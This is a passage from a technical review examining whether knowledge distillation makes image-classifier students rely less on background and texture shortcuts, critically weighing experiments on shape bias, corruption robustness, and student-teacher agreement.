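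The comparison has other weaknesses. Thapa used CIFAR-10's test images for validation and tuned the temperature by hand, which may have favoured the distilled student. Training stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs (passes through the data), so the two students may have trained for different lengths of time. The distilled student may also have had extra training, because the thesis describes it as new in one passage but as already fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 in a figure caption.

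According to the thesis, only the student's last layer was trainable. If so, distillation could only have changed how much weight that layer gave to features from ImageNet. It could not have taught the student new features, such as a better wing detector. Changing the weights could still reduce the use of the background, but that is a narrower effect than one would expect from training a whole network with soft labels.

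Thapa also tested the guess using SHAP, a method that assigns each pixel in an image a positive or negative contribution to a class's score. The contributions add up to the difference between the score for that image and the average score for a set of reference images. Thapa outlined the object by hand in ten photographs, one per class, and added up the contributions inside and outside the outline separately.

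The object's net contribution was higher for the distilled student in all ten photographs (p = 0.002). The background's net contribution did not change significantly (p = 0.19), though it rose in six of the ten. Five further photographs, from classes where the results had been inconsistent, were inconclusive. In the photograph of a bird, the object's contribution rose from 1,682 to 2,926 and the background's fell from 5,385 to 5,063, so the background still contributed more than the bird.

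This result is mildly favourable to distillation. In the bird photograph, the object's share of the total rose from 24% to 37%, and a student should be harder to mislead if its object evidence grows while its background evidence stays the same. However, the result doesn't support the original guess that the student uses the background less. Thapa accepts the hypothesis about the object without counting the background scores, reasoning that a sea or a road may legitimately help to tell a ship from a truck in such small images. Like other heat maps, SHAP also can't separate shape from texture.

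A university committee accepted the thesis in August 2022. Thapa posted it online that October, and the listing shows only one version and no journal publication. The claim about confusion matrices is therefore best treated as one student's hypothesis, which the accompanying test did not confirm.

### Other indirect signs

The undated blog post *knowledge distillation is not just compression*, by a PhD student, shhrreeyyy, describes a similar experiment on CIFAR-10. A small convolutional student reached 87.61% accuracy without distillation and 88.60% with distillation from a ResNet-18. The post has no confusion matrix for either version of the student, and a bug prevented the planned comparison of which image regions the two versions rely on.

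Its training curves suggest a way to control for overall accuracy. The distilled student trailed the other student by 67% to 73% after 10 epochs and by 76% to 77% after 20, but led by 82% to 81% after 30. At some point between epochs 20 and 30, the two students made equally many mistakes, and comparing their confusion matrices then would show only differences in the kind of mistake. Thapa found a similar crossing. However, a half-trained student may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a finished one, and the comparison still would not show what role the background played.

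shhrreeyyy also trained simple classifiers on the students' internal activations. In the third block of layers, such a classifier could tell animals from vehicles 61% of the time for the distilled student and 54% for the hard-label one. A better separation of animals from vehicles would reduce confusion between birds and airplanes even if the student used the sky exactly as before. The author is wary of these results, though, because the same method recovered almost nothing about the ten individual classes, and a bug may be responsible.

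In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) found that a hard-label network's confusion matrix resembles the teacher's average soft labels. They also compared the features used by 20 hard-label ResNet-18s and 20 distilled ones on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They reduced each network's last layer before the output to 50 components, grouped components that behaved alike across networks, and counted a feature as active when it passed a threshold. The hard-label networks used about 71 features per image and the distilled ones about 60. Distillation mainly removed features that were active on only a few images.

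Kang and Kim conclude that the frequently used features help with classification and are not merely common patterns such as background, but their measurements don't establish this. A detector for blue sky would be active on many images and would help classify birds, airplanes and ships, so it could easily survive when rarer features disappear. Kang and Kim would have had to change the backgrounds and see which features responded to find out.

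### Noisy and blurred images

The case for corruption scores is that noise and blur damage fine texture more than they damage a large outline, so a student that relies on shape should lose less accuracy. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the usual measure, mean corruption error or mCE, in 2019. In its normalised form it is

mCE = 100 × (1/C) × Σ_c (E_c / R_c)

Here C is the number of corruption types, E_c is the classifier's error rate on images with corruption c, and R_c is the error rate of a fixed reference network on the same images. A lower score is better, and a score of 100 means the classifier does about as badly as the reference network.

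Because mCE divides the student's error on each corruption by the reference network's error, R_c, a one-point improvement lowers mCE more when R_c is smaller. Suppose a student misclassifies 60% of blurred images and 40% of noisy ones, while the reference network misclassifies 80% and 50%. The student's plain average error is 50%, but its mCE is (75 + 80) / 2 = 77.5. If the student then improves by five percentage points on blurred images, mCE falls by 3.1. The same improvement on noisy images lowers it by 5.0. Some authors also call the plain average mCE, so it helps to check which one a paper reports before comparing results.

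*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* includes hard-label and plainly distilled students among its baselines. All of them used the same optimiser, schedule, data augmentation and training budget. The scores come from CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to CIFAR-100 test images, at the highest of its five severities. Each figure is an average over three runs, and "clean" means the uncorrupted test images.

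| Teacher → student | mCE, hard-label | mCE, distilled | Fall in mCE | Clean accuracy, hard-label | Clean accuracy, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 0.8 | 78.79% | 80.22% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 2.2 | 73.33% | 74.74% |
| ResNet-32×4 → ResNet-8×4 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 1.5 | 71.90% | 73.32% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 1.5 | 71.49% | 73.38% |
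| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 1.4 | 71.10% | 73.68% |
| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNet-V2 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 1.6 | 63.26% | 66.72% |

Distillation lowered mCE for all six pairs, and the equal training budgets make this a better comparison than most. But clean accuracy also rose for all six, by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The two improvements are in different units. The mCE scores are probably normalised against a reference network, though the paper's main text does not name one. If the ResNet-8×4's score of 99.6 were a plain error rate, the trained network would be doing worse than random guessing, which is wrong 99% of the time with 100 classes. A fall of 1.5 in mCE therefore does not mean a gain of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy.

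Proportional reductions are easier to compare because they don't depend on the overall scale. Distillation reduced the students' errors on clean images by 5% to 9% but their mCE by only 1% to 2%, so they gained proportionally less on corrupted images than on clean ones. That may be partly because the most severe corruptions leave little to recognise, so it would be useful to add milder ones. A better test of robustness would subtract each student's clean error from its error on corrupted images, with both as plain percentages.

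Even a clear gain in robustness to noise and blur would be weak evidence that a student relies less on backgrounds. These corruptions cover the whole picture, including the part behind the object. Blur may remove a bird's beak and feathers but leave the sky blue, so a student that relied heavily on the sky might still classify blurred images well. Robustness to corruptions is more closely linked to texture, but a student can become less sensitive to noise without making more use of shape. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* cautions that corruptions alone are not shortcut benchmarks, and adds tests on stylised and other unusual images.

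In another experiment, Thapa corrupted the training images instead of the test images, taking a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set and putting a black square over the centre of some of the images. Each square covered roughly 80% of the picture or more. With squares on 95% of the images, distillation improved accuracy on intact test images by about 12 points, its largest gain, though the results varied a lot between runs. Distillation may have helped most here because the student had the fewest whole objects to learn from. But most of these training images showed little except a strip around the edge, which is usually background, so the gain could have come from learning to use the background better.

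## How soft labels could change which cue the student uses

A soft label is only a list of probabilities. It doesn't specify where the bird is or how much water surrounds it, so it isn't obvious how matching it could move a student from one cue to another. Ojha and colleagues argue that it could, because a teacher's scores on enough images tightly constrain the student's boundary between classes. The argument is exact for linear classifiers and much less secure for deep networks.

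### Recovering a linear teacher from its scores

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the total is zero. Take an input x_i with m features and a hard label y_i of +1 or −1. Training on hard labels requires only that, for every example,

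(W · x_i + c) · y_i > 0

If one choice of W and c satisfies these inequalities, many others do too, because the boundary can usually tilt a little without crossing an example. Some of those boundaries may depend on quite different features.

A distilled student has to reproduce the teacher's score itself:

W_S · x_i + c_S = z_i, where z_i = W_T · x_i + c_T

The m weights and the constant make m + 1 unknowns, so m + 1 examples with independent equations determine exactly one solution. The teacher's weights and constant satisfy those equations, so the student must end up with the same weights, constant and boundary.

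Ojha and colleagues also describe this geometrically. The teacher's score shows how far an example is from the boundary, while a hard label shows only which side it is on. If a circle with that distance as its radius is drawn around each example, the student's boundary has to touch all the circles.

Real teachers supply probabilities rather than scores, but with two classes the student can recover the score as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of class 1. Scores of 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.881 and 0.982, while the hard label is 1 in both cases.

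### An example with two cues

Suppose an image has only two features, evidence s from the object's shape and evidence b from the background. Positive values favour "waterbird" and negative values favour "landbird". The student's score is w_s · s + w_b · b, and the teacher, which ignores the background, scores the image 2s. The training set has two images, both of waterbirds over water. The first has (s, b) = (1, 1). The second has (s, b) = (2, 1), because the bird's outline is clearer but there is no more water around it.

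The teacher's scores are 2 and 4, so the student needs

w_s + w_b = 2
2w_s + w_b = 4

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w_s = 2, so w_b = 0. The student gives the background no weight, even though its training data include no waterbirds on land. Hard labels require only that both scores be positive. Weights of (0, 1), which use only the background, meet that condition with scores of 1 and 1. For a waterbird on land, (1, −1), the distilled student's score is 2 and the background-only student's is −1, so only the distilled student is right. Adding landbirds that mirror the two waterbirds, (−1, −1) and (−2, −1), changes nothing for either student.

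Hard labels allow the weights (0, 1) but don't necessarily lead to them. With the usual cross-entropy loss and weights that start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves w_s and w_b in the ratio 3 to 2, so the hard-label student begins by using both cues. Its later weights depend on the training procedure, whereas the soft labels completely determine the distilled student's weights.

This works only because shape and background vary differently across the two images. Replace the second image with (2, 2), so that the background gets stronger exactly as the shape does. The teacher's scores are still 2 and 4, but now both equations reduce to w_s + w_b = 2. Weights of (2, 0) satisfy that, and so do weights of (0, 2). If the student minimises half the squared error, the gradient is

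5 · (w_s + w_b − 2) · (1, 1)

Every step therefore changes the two weights by the same amount, and gradient descent from zero stops at (1, 1). The student gives the background and the shape equal weight, although the teacher gives the background none. A student trained on hard labels would also keep its two weights equal on these images, so distillation does not change which cues the student uses.

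By the same equations, a student can also learn a shortcut from its teacher. A teacher that uses only the background, with a score of 2b, gives the images (1, 1) and (2, 1) the same score of 2. The only student that matches both scores has weights of (0, 2), so it also uses only the background.

| Training images | Teacher | Teacher's scores | Student's weights (shape, background) | Student's score for a waterbird on land, (1, −1) |
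|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 2s | 2 and 4 | (2, 0) | 2, correct |
| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 2b | 2 and 2 | (0, 2) | −2, wrong |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 2s | 2 and 4 | (1, 1) | 0, undecided |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 2b | 2 and 4 | (1, 1) | 0, undecided |

The teachers' scores are identical in the last two rows, so these images provide a student with no information about whether its teacher uses the shape or the background.

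Real photographs probably lie in between. Even if every waterbird in a training set is over water, some birds are clearer than others and some pictures contain more water, and these differences need not go together. Soft labels could then separate the cues without any counterexamples, but this may take a lot of training. If a student learns from the shape-only teacher on (1, 1) and (2, 1) in very small steps, its weights are (1.52, 0.77) after one unit of training time, (1.87, 0.21) after ten and (2.00, 0.00) after fifty. It quickly learns to give roughly the right scores, but only slowly stops using the background.

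### How closely students match their teachers

The boundary argument assumes that the student matches the teacher's scores. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed that deep networks often don't. They measured how often the student and teacher gave the same top answer on test images, which they call fidelity, separately from accuracy. They trained the students on soft labels alone, so hard labels could not have caused the mismatch.

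Distillation results on handwritten digits were consistent with the linear argument. A small network trained on 200 digits was about 85% accurate, and a student of the same design, distilled from it on a very large set of digits and letters, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. Agreement was much lower on harder tasks. A ResNet-50 distilled from another ResNet-50 on ImageNet agreed with its teacher on 85.5% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a student reached about 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks, using the best of many data augmentation methods.

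The student's size was not the main reason students failed to match their teachers. Doubling a student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points, and students with the same architecture as their teachers also disagreed with them. The remaining explanations are the two problems from the example with two cues, too little information in the training images and training that stops short of the solution. Stanton and colleagues found some evidence of the first, since extra or altered images helped slightly, but they regard the second as the main cause. A ResNet-20 agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the student's training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

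They then started the student from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights in the mix, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. With 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. So a matching student exists, but gradient descent from an ordinary starting point doesn't find it.

This is a serious problem for the boundary argument, but it is hard to say how much it matters for shortcuts. The 15% disagreement may have nothing to do with the background. High agreement also wouldn't prove that the student uses the teacher's cue. On images in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a perfect teacher that used only shape and a student that used only the background would agree 95% of the time.

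Ojha and colleagues confirm that distillation raises agreement between student and teacher very little on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they report larger increases on types of image that neither network saw in training. The table gives their results for two convolutional networks, a VGG-19 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of the hard-label student's disagreements with the teacher that distillation removed.

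| Test images | Agreement with teacher, hard-label student | Agreement with teacher, distilled student | Rise in points | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 1.6 | 7% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 3.9 | 6% |
| Stylised images | 21.7% | 28.8% | 7.1 | 9% |
| Cue-conflict images | 22.8% | 29.3% | 6.5 | 8% |
| Edge drawings | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 7% |
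| Silhouettes | 12.8% | 31.3% | 18.4 | 21% |

The reply is reasonable but weaker than the rises suggest. Ojha and colleagues note that unfamiliar images leave more room for improvement, and distillation removed about the same share of disagreement everywhere except on silhouettes. The silhouette result is also uncertain, because it averages two runs that differed widely and because, in the paper's text, Ojha and colleagues report the large rise for edge drawings instead. The distilled students also trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, and the hard-label students for 90. But soft labels made up only a tenth of the loss for this pair, so a larger distillation weight might have had a larger effect.

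They also compared decision boundaries. The teacher was trained on plain digits, digits with randomly coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto patches of photographs, while its students were trained only on the plain digits. The researchers picked three images at a time, took the plane through them in pixel space, and measured how far two networks' predictions overlapped across it. On plain digits, the overlap with the teacher was 0.91 for the hard-label student and 0.93 for the student trained with plain distillation. Distillation raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.67 on coloured digits and from 0.47 to 0.59 on digits over photographs. The student's boundary thus moved towards the teacher's on backgrounds the student had never seen, as the linear argument predicts. Digits are an easy case, though, and Stanton and colleagues also easily got a close match on them.

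Ojha and colleagues also tested students on adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes designed to make a particular network fail. Images made to fool a ResNet-50 teacher, and that succeeded, also fooled a hard-label ResNet-18 44% of the time and a distilled one 52% of the time. Images designed for an unrelated network fooled two VGG-11 students at similar rates, 69% for the hard-label student and 71% for the distilled one. The distilled students therefore seem to have picked up something specific to the teacher, rather than a general weakness to adversarial images. This did not depend on a gain in accuracy, because another distilled student was easier to fool with the teacher's images than its hard-label counterpart despite being slightly less accurate.

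This didn't happen when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet-18. The two students' fooling rates were both about 22%. A ResNet-18's internal responses also became more like those of a ResNet-50 teacher, but they became more like those of a transformer teacher only at the output. A teacher that uses a desirable cue may therefore be of limited use if its architecture is very different from the student's.

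Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, re-examined whether distillation transfers knowledge, using more than 4,000 trained networks for images, sound and text. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the student resembled the teacher more than two controls did. The controls were an independently trained network and a student whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Knowledge transferred in some settings, but the effect was often marginal. Where it was substantial, the student's agreement with the teacher usually rose more on images the teacher got wrong than on images it got right.

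Part of this asymmetry may arise because agreement has more room to rise on the teacher's mistakes. If a control already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the images the teacher gets right but on only 40% of those the teacher gets wrong, agreement can rise by at most 5 points on the correct answers and 60 on the mistakes. Whatever the cause, mistakes seem to pass to the student at least as readily as correct answers, and an ordinary teacher's mistakes can include shortcut errors, such as calling a waterbird on land a landbird.

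### Gradient descent and dominant patterns

Students differ from their teachers in a systematic way. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students tend to exaggerate their teachers' confidence levels. In all 18 image settings, the student was less confident than the teacher on test images where the teacher's confidence was low. The researchers attribute this to gradient descent, which learns dominant patterns in the data before weaker ones.

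In a linear model, one can divide the training data into independent directions and give each a strength λ, which is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction. A model that starts with zero weights and trains on labels for time t has learned this fraction of its final weight along the direction:

1 − e^(−λt)

If a teacher trains on labels for time T and a student then trains on the teacher's outputs for time t, the student's fraction is

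(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in linear self-distillation, when the student has progressed as far as the teacher along a strong direction, it has always learned less than the teacher along a weaker one. This happens because the teacher learns the weaker direction incompletely, and the student then learns the teacher's outputs incompletely. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the teacher is also the hard-label student, and the theorem compares training on soft labels with training on hard labels.

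In the example with two cues, the images (1, 1) and (2, 1) have a strong direction, along which shape and background increase together (λ = 6.85), and a weak direction, along which shape increases as background decreases (λ = 0.15). The weak direction distinguishes the cues. Suppose a network trains directly on the correct scores, 2s, for ten units of time. Its weights on shape and background are then (1.87, 0.21). If an identical network trains on this teacher's scores for ten units, its weights are (1.77, 0.37). Distillation has increased the weight on background by about three quarters, although the correct scores depend only on shape.

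Nagarajan and colleagues did not test shortcuts, so the idea that their effect could favour one is an inference. They did see the same preference for strong directions in a small fully connected network trained on digits and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. If the strongest pattern in a set of bird photographs is that water goes with waterbirds, distillation could strengthen a student's reliance on water. In a dataset with large, centred objects and varied backgrounds, the strongest pattern may well be shape, and the same effect would then strengthen reliance on shape. In the linear case, the effect fades as the teacher trains for longer, because the factor 1 − e^(−λT) approaches 1.

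Another of their experiments suggests a more specific danger. They gave a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels and distilled a ResNet-56 into an identical network. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. This helped, and test accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.7%. But to a classifier that relies mainly on the background, a waterbird on land looks much like a mislabelled landbird, because its correct label contradicts the dominant pattern. If distillation treats such birds like label errors, the student will learn less from them than a hard-label student would. This is speculation beyond the published experiments, but it would be easy to check by recording the student's confidence on the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set.

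### Rare features and confused classes

Kang and Kim used a very different method, feature analysis, and also found that distillation favours common patterns. Distillation made students use fewer features per image and made those features more like the teacher's. The ResNet-18 students shared 170 groups of features with their ResNet-152 teachers, while the hard-label networks shared 96.

Kang and Kim regard the loss of rare features as useful regularisation, because a feature active on only a few images may reflect chance details of those images. That is plausible for accuracy in general, but common background features, such as a detector for blue sky, could survive. The lost features might include some that help with unusual combinations, such as a waterbird in a forest, or equally some that a hard-label network uses only to memorise those few images, in which case losing them would do no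 harm on new images.

Kang and Kim found a correlation of about 0.85 between the confusion matrix of a network trained on hard labels and the teacher's average soft labels for each class, excluding the correct class. Much of the information about which classes resemble each other is therefore available from the mistakes of a network that never had a teacher. Kang and Kim then used a network's own confusion rates as its soft labels, which raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.9% to 76.9% with the same number of training passes.

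The boundary argument doesn't apply to these class averages. In the example with two cues, the student learns to use shape from differences in the teacher's score between waterbirds, but an average is the same for every waterbird. The averages may even encode the shortcut. If hard-label networks confuse birds with airplanes because both appear against the sky, soft labels built from those mistakes will group birds with airplanes for the same reason. Kang and Kim noticed that some confusions, such as bird with car, were unhelpful and became stronger when training on them went on for too long.

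### Separating the teacher's knowledge from softer labels

Soft labels might also change which cue a student uses simply because they spread probability over several classes. Label smoothing does this without a teacher, by taking a little probability from the correct class and dividing it evenly among the others. If it had the same effect as distillation on the choice of cue, the teacher's own choice of cue would be irrelevant.

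In the example with two cues, smoothing has the opposite effect to the shape-only teacher on the same two images. Suppose every waterbird gets a target probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a score of 2.94. To give both (1, 1) and (2, 1) that score, the student needs weights of (0, 2.94), so it relies entirely on the background. This is because the background is equally strong in both images, and a constant target favours the most constant cue. If the second image were (1, 2), smoothing would favour the shape. A real network has far more features to choose from, so the example shows only that smoothing and distillation can have opposite effects.

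Ojha and colleagues tested whether soft labels alone make a student less sensitive to colour. They made artificial soft labels by adding random noise to the hard label and applying a softmax, then trained a ResNet-18 to match them. These labels contain nothing that a teacher has learned. The student's predictions became only marginally more consistent when an image's colours changed, a much smaller gain than with a teacher trained on altered colours. An ordinary ResNet-50 teacher also had little effect, raising the agreement between its student's predictions for a photograph and a recoloured copy by less than three points.

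The hard-label student classified 70.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.5% for the student with artificial soft labels and 71.1% for the student with the colour-trained teacher. Artificial labels produced almost half of the gain in accuracy but little of the change in sensitivity to colour. An improvement in accuracy after distillation is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned to use the teacher's cues.

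The amount of data the student has seems to affect how much of the accuracy gain comes from softening the labels. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) compared hard labels, label smoothing and distillation on CIFAR-100, giving the student different shares of the teacher's training data.

| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with hard labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
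|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 points | +25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 points | +8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 points | +2.1 points |

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that distillation is more than label smoothing, and the difference is very large when the student has little data. A student with a tenth of the images benefits from a teacher that has seen the rest. When both have the same images, distillation's advantage over smoothing shrinks to less than two points. This makes it less surprising that Mason-Williams and colleagues often got their best accuracy from students whose artificial teacher gave every class the same probability.

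Most comparisons of distilled and hard-label students on shortcuts use the same images for both networks, so label softening could explain much of any improvement they find. Ojha and colleagues' control covers only colour. A similar experiment on backgrounds would need four otherwise identical students, trained respectively on hard labels, artificial soft labels, an ordinary teacher's labels and a debiased teacher's labels. The artificial labels should match the debiased teacher's average probability for the correct class, so that the two sets of labels don't also differ in how soft they are.

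## Whether a preference for shape passes from teacher to student

A teacher can pass on a preference for shape only if it has one. An ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't, since its shape bias on cue-conflict images is only about 22%. Ojha and colleagues therefore used a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made by using style transfer to repaint each ImageNet photograph in the style of an arbitrary painting. The labels stay the same, so texture no longer helps to predict the class and the network has to rely mainly on shape.

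### A teacher trained on stylised images

The teacher had a shape bias of about 0.81, while the student, a ResNet-18, had one of about 0.21 when it trained alone. Distillation used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the student never saw a repainted image and could learn about shape only from the teacher's outputs. Ojha and colleagues tried a lower and a higher distillation weight.

| Network | Distillation weight | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
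|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised teacher | – | 0.81 | 60.2% |
| Hard-label student | 0 | 0.21 | 70.0% |
| Distilled student, lower weight | 0.1 | 0.26 | 70.7% |
| Distilled student, higher weight | 0.9 | 0.50 | 61.5% |

The hard-label student gave nearly four texture answers for every shape answer. The student with the higher weight gave equal numbers of each, which is a large change given that it was trained only on ordinary photographs.

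The table swaps the soft-label weights given in the paper's appendix, which appears to have reversed them. The appendix lists a weight of 0.9 for the "lower" setting and 0.1 for the "higher" one, which contradicts its own definition of the two settings. The accuracies also suggest a swap, because a student whose loss comes mostly from matching a teacher with 60.2% accuracy should end up close to that accuracy, and the "higher" student is the one that does.

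The higher weight lowered the student's accuracy by 8.6 points, 87% of the way from the hard-label student's accuracy to the teacher's. It moved shape bias only 48% of the way, so the student acquired more of the teacher's weakness on ordinary photographs than of its preference for shape. With the lower weight, accuracy rose slightly and shape bias moved only 8% of the way to the teacher's. Someone who tuned the weight for accuracy, as is usual, would choose the lower one, and the student would acquire very little of the teacher's preference for shape.

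Each score is an average over two students of the same teacher, and the two runs differed very little. The rise from 0.21 to 0.26 is therefore probably real for this teacher, but results from one teacher can't show how much the result would vary with another. Ojha and colleagues also give only the ratio, not the numbers of shape and texture answers behind it. Given the drop in accuracy, the student with a shape bias of 0.50 may have recognised more shapes than before, or just fewer textures.

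They also tried two methods that match the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. Neither raised the student's shape bias above 0.25, even with a higher weight. Plain distillation was more effective, although it uses only the teacher's outputs.

### The parallel test with colour

The colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues had the same design, with a teacher trained on recoloured photographs and a student that saw none. A student trained only on hard labels gave the same answer for a photograph and its recoloured copy 71.3% of the time. Distillation from the colour-trained teacher raised this to 82.1%, whereas distillation from an ordinary ResNet-50 raised it only to 74.0%, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the teacher's colour training. The advantage persisted under stronger colour changes than those in the teacher's training. At the strongest level tested,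 agreement was 39.6% for the hard-label student and 55.2% for the distilled student.

Unlike the preference for shape, the insensitivity to colour did not lower the student's accuracy. The students of the colour-trained teacher and the ordinary teacher both classified 71.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, probably because the colour-trained teacher was itself accurate on ordinary photographs (75.3%). The shape experiment lacks a comparable control, because Ojha and colleagues do not report the shape bias of a ResNet-18 distilled from an ordinary ResNet-50.

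### A vision transformer as the teacher

A better teacher would combine a high shape bias with high accuracy on ordinary photographs. Vision transformers are candidates because they tend to have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks, even without stylised training images. Ojha and colleagues used a transformer with a shape bias of 0.615 and an accuracy of 75.9% to teach a ResNet-18, but the student's shape bias was 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the student trained on hard labels.

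The result for colour was similar. When Ojha and colleagues repeated that experiment with Swin-Tiny, another transformer, the student's agreement at the mildest of four fixed strengths of recolouring rose from 60.8% to 62.5%, compared with 75.3% with a ResNet-50 teacher. They suggest that the two kinds of network process images too differently for current distillation methods to overcome. This fits their finding that a ResNet-18 distilled from a transformer was no easier to fool with its teacher's adversarial images.

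The shape result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because soft labels had a weight of 0.2 and hard labels a weight of 1.0, which gave soft labels only a sixth of the total. If the transformer had passed on its preference as effectively as the stylised teacher did with a weight of 0.1, the student's shape bias would have risen by only about 0.03. The experiment suggests even that small rise is unlikely, but it can't show what would happen at a weight of 0.9, where the stylised teacher had most of its effect.

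A transformer teacher can at least influence a transformer student. On cue-conflict images, distillation from Swin-Base raised a Swin-Tiny student's agreement with its teacher from 37.3% to 42.6%. This is consistent with the explanation based on architecture, but the agreement rate doesn't measure whether the shared answers followed shape or texture.

### A teacher trained on event-camera recordings

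In *The Shape of Events*, a September 2026 preprint, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki used a teacher that received only event-camera recordings rather than ordinary photographs. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so a plain, motionless surface produces no signal, while the edge of an object produces a strong one as soon as something moves. Textured surfaces can also produce a signal, but less reliably than outlines.

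The teacher was a ResNet-34 trained on N-ImageNet, a dataset recorded by pointing an event camera at ImageNet photographs on a monitor. Every recording therefore has a matching photograph. During distillation, the teacher received the recording and the student, also a ResNet-34, received the photograph. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities through the standard distillation loss at temperature 3.

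Kihara and colleagues also trained students with teachers given ordinary photographs, greyscale photographs, photographs with only pure black and pure white pixels, or algorithm-generated edge maps. The table gives the results, and its last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate collection of drawings.

| Teacher's input | Distillation weight | Student's shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
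|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 0.212 | 73.9% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.2 | 0.214 | 74.7% | 24.4% |
| Grey photographs | 0.2 | 0.251 | 74.6% | 25.6% |
| Edge maps | 0.2 | 0.270 | 71.2% | 27.9% |
| Black-and-white images | 0.2 | 0.284 | 64.8% | 23.5% |
| Event recordings | 0.2 | 0.375 | 69.7% | 28.1% |
| Event recordings | 1.0 | 0.487 | 53.5% | 24.5% |

When every teacher had the same weight of 0.2, the event teacher raised the student's shape bias the most. Soft labels alone had almost no effect, and removing colour or reducing the teacher's input to edges had a modest effect. The results also partly answer the objection that shape bias can rise just because a network gets worse at textures. Compared with the hard-label student, the event teacher's student was 4.4 points more accurate on sketches, although it was 4.2 points less accurate on photographs. It was also more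 accurate on black-and-white images (49.0% against 41.4%).

The student trained on soft labels alone is less convincing evidence. Its shape bias was higher still, but it recognised fewer sketches than the student with a weight of 0.2, and its accuracy on black-and-white images fell to 34.9%, below that of the hard-label student. It also never saw a random crop, because the soft-label part of the loss used plain central crops, while the hard-label part used random crops and other strong alterations. A small crop often cuts off an object's outline and may well encourage a network to rely on texture. Some of the rise in shape bias from 0.375 to 0.487 could therefore come from the change in crops, and no student was trained only on an ordinary teacher's soft labels to rule this out.

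Another possible explanation is that the event teacher was a poor classifier. It got only 48.4% of its recordings right, so its soft labels were probably much more spread out than an ordinary teacher's. Kihara and colleagues reply that spread-out labels alone wouldn't produce such a consistent shift towards edges. The edge-map teacher is better evidence for this, because it was also fairly inaccurate, at 55.8%, yet its student's shape bias was only 0.270. But soft labels from an ordinary teacher, made equally uncertain, would be a cleaner control.

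Kihara and colleagues trained each model with one random seed, so small differences, such as the one between 0.251 and 0.270, mean little. They also trained the students of the ordinary, grey and black-and-white teachers at a lower learning rate than the event and hard-label students. The edge-map student had the same training recipe as the event student, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When they retrained the hard-label and event students for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation, the gain on sketches shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0, and the loss on photographs grew to 5.1. They do not report shape bias for these longer runs.

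The shift towards shape also appeared with two other convolutional architectures, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Base. The loss of accuracy ranged from 3.1 points for ConvNeXt-Base to 13.1 for VGG-16. How much of the teacher's preference reached any of these students is unknown, because the cue-conflict images are ordinary pictures and Kihara and colleagues did not measure the event teacher's shape bias.

If the only aim is a higher shape bias, training directly on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images may work better than distillation. A ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues trained this way reached a shape bias of 0.428 and 72.2% accuracy on photographs. Both figures were higher than those of the event student with a weight of 0.2, although the directly trained network had twice as many training images.

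### Ordinary convolutional teachers

Most convolutional students learn from a convolutional teacher trained on ordinary photographs. The second row of the table above appears to be the only published cue-conflict score for such a student. Distillation raised the student's accuracy from 73.9% to 74.7%, but its shape bias barely changed (0.214 against 0.212).

That teacher was no larger than its student, whereas distillation usually starts from a larger network. But a larger teacher of the same kind probably wouldn't increase the student's shape bias much. An ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 have nearly the same shape bias, 22% and 21%, so even a ResNet-18 student that copied the ResNet-50's preference perfectly would gain only about one percentage point. More accurate soft labels could still improve the student in many other ways.

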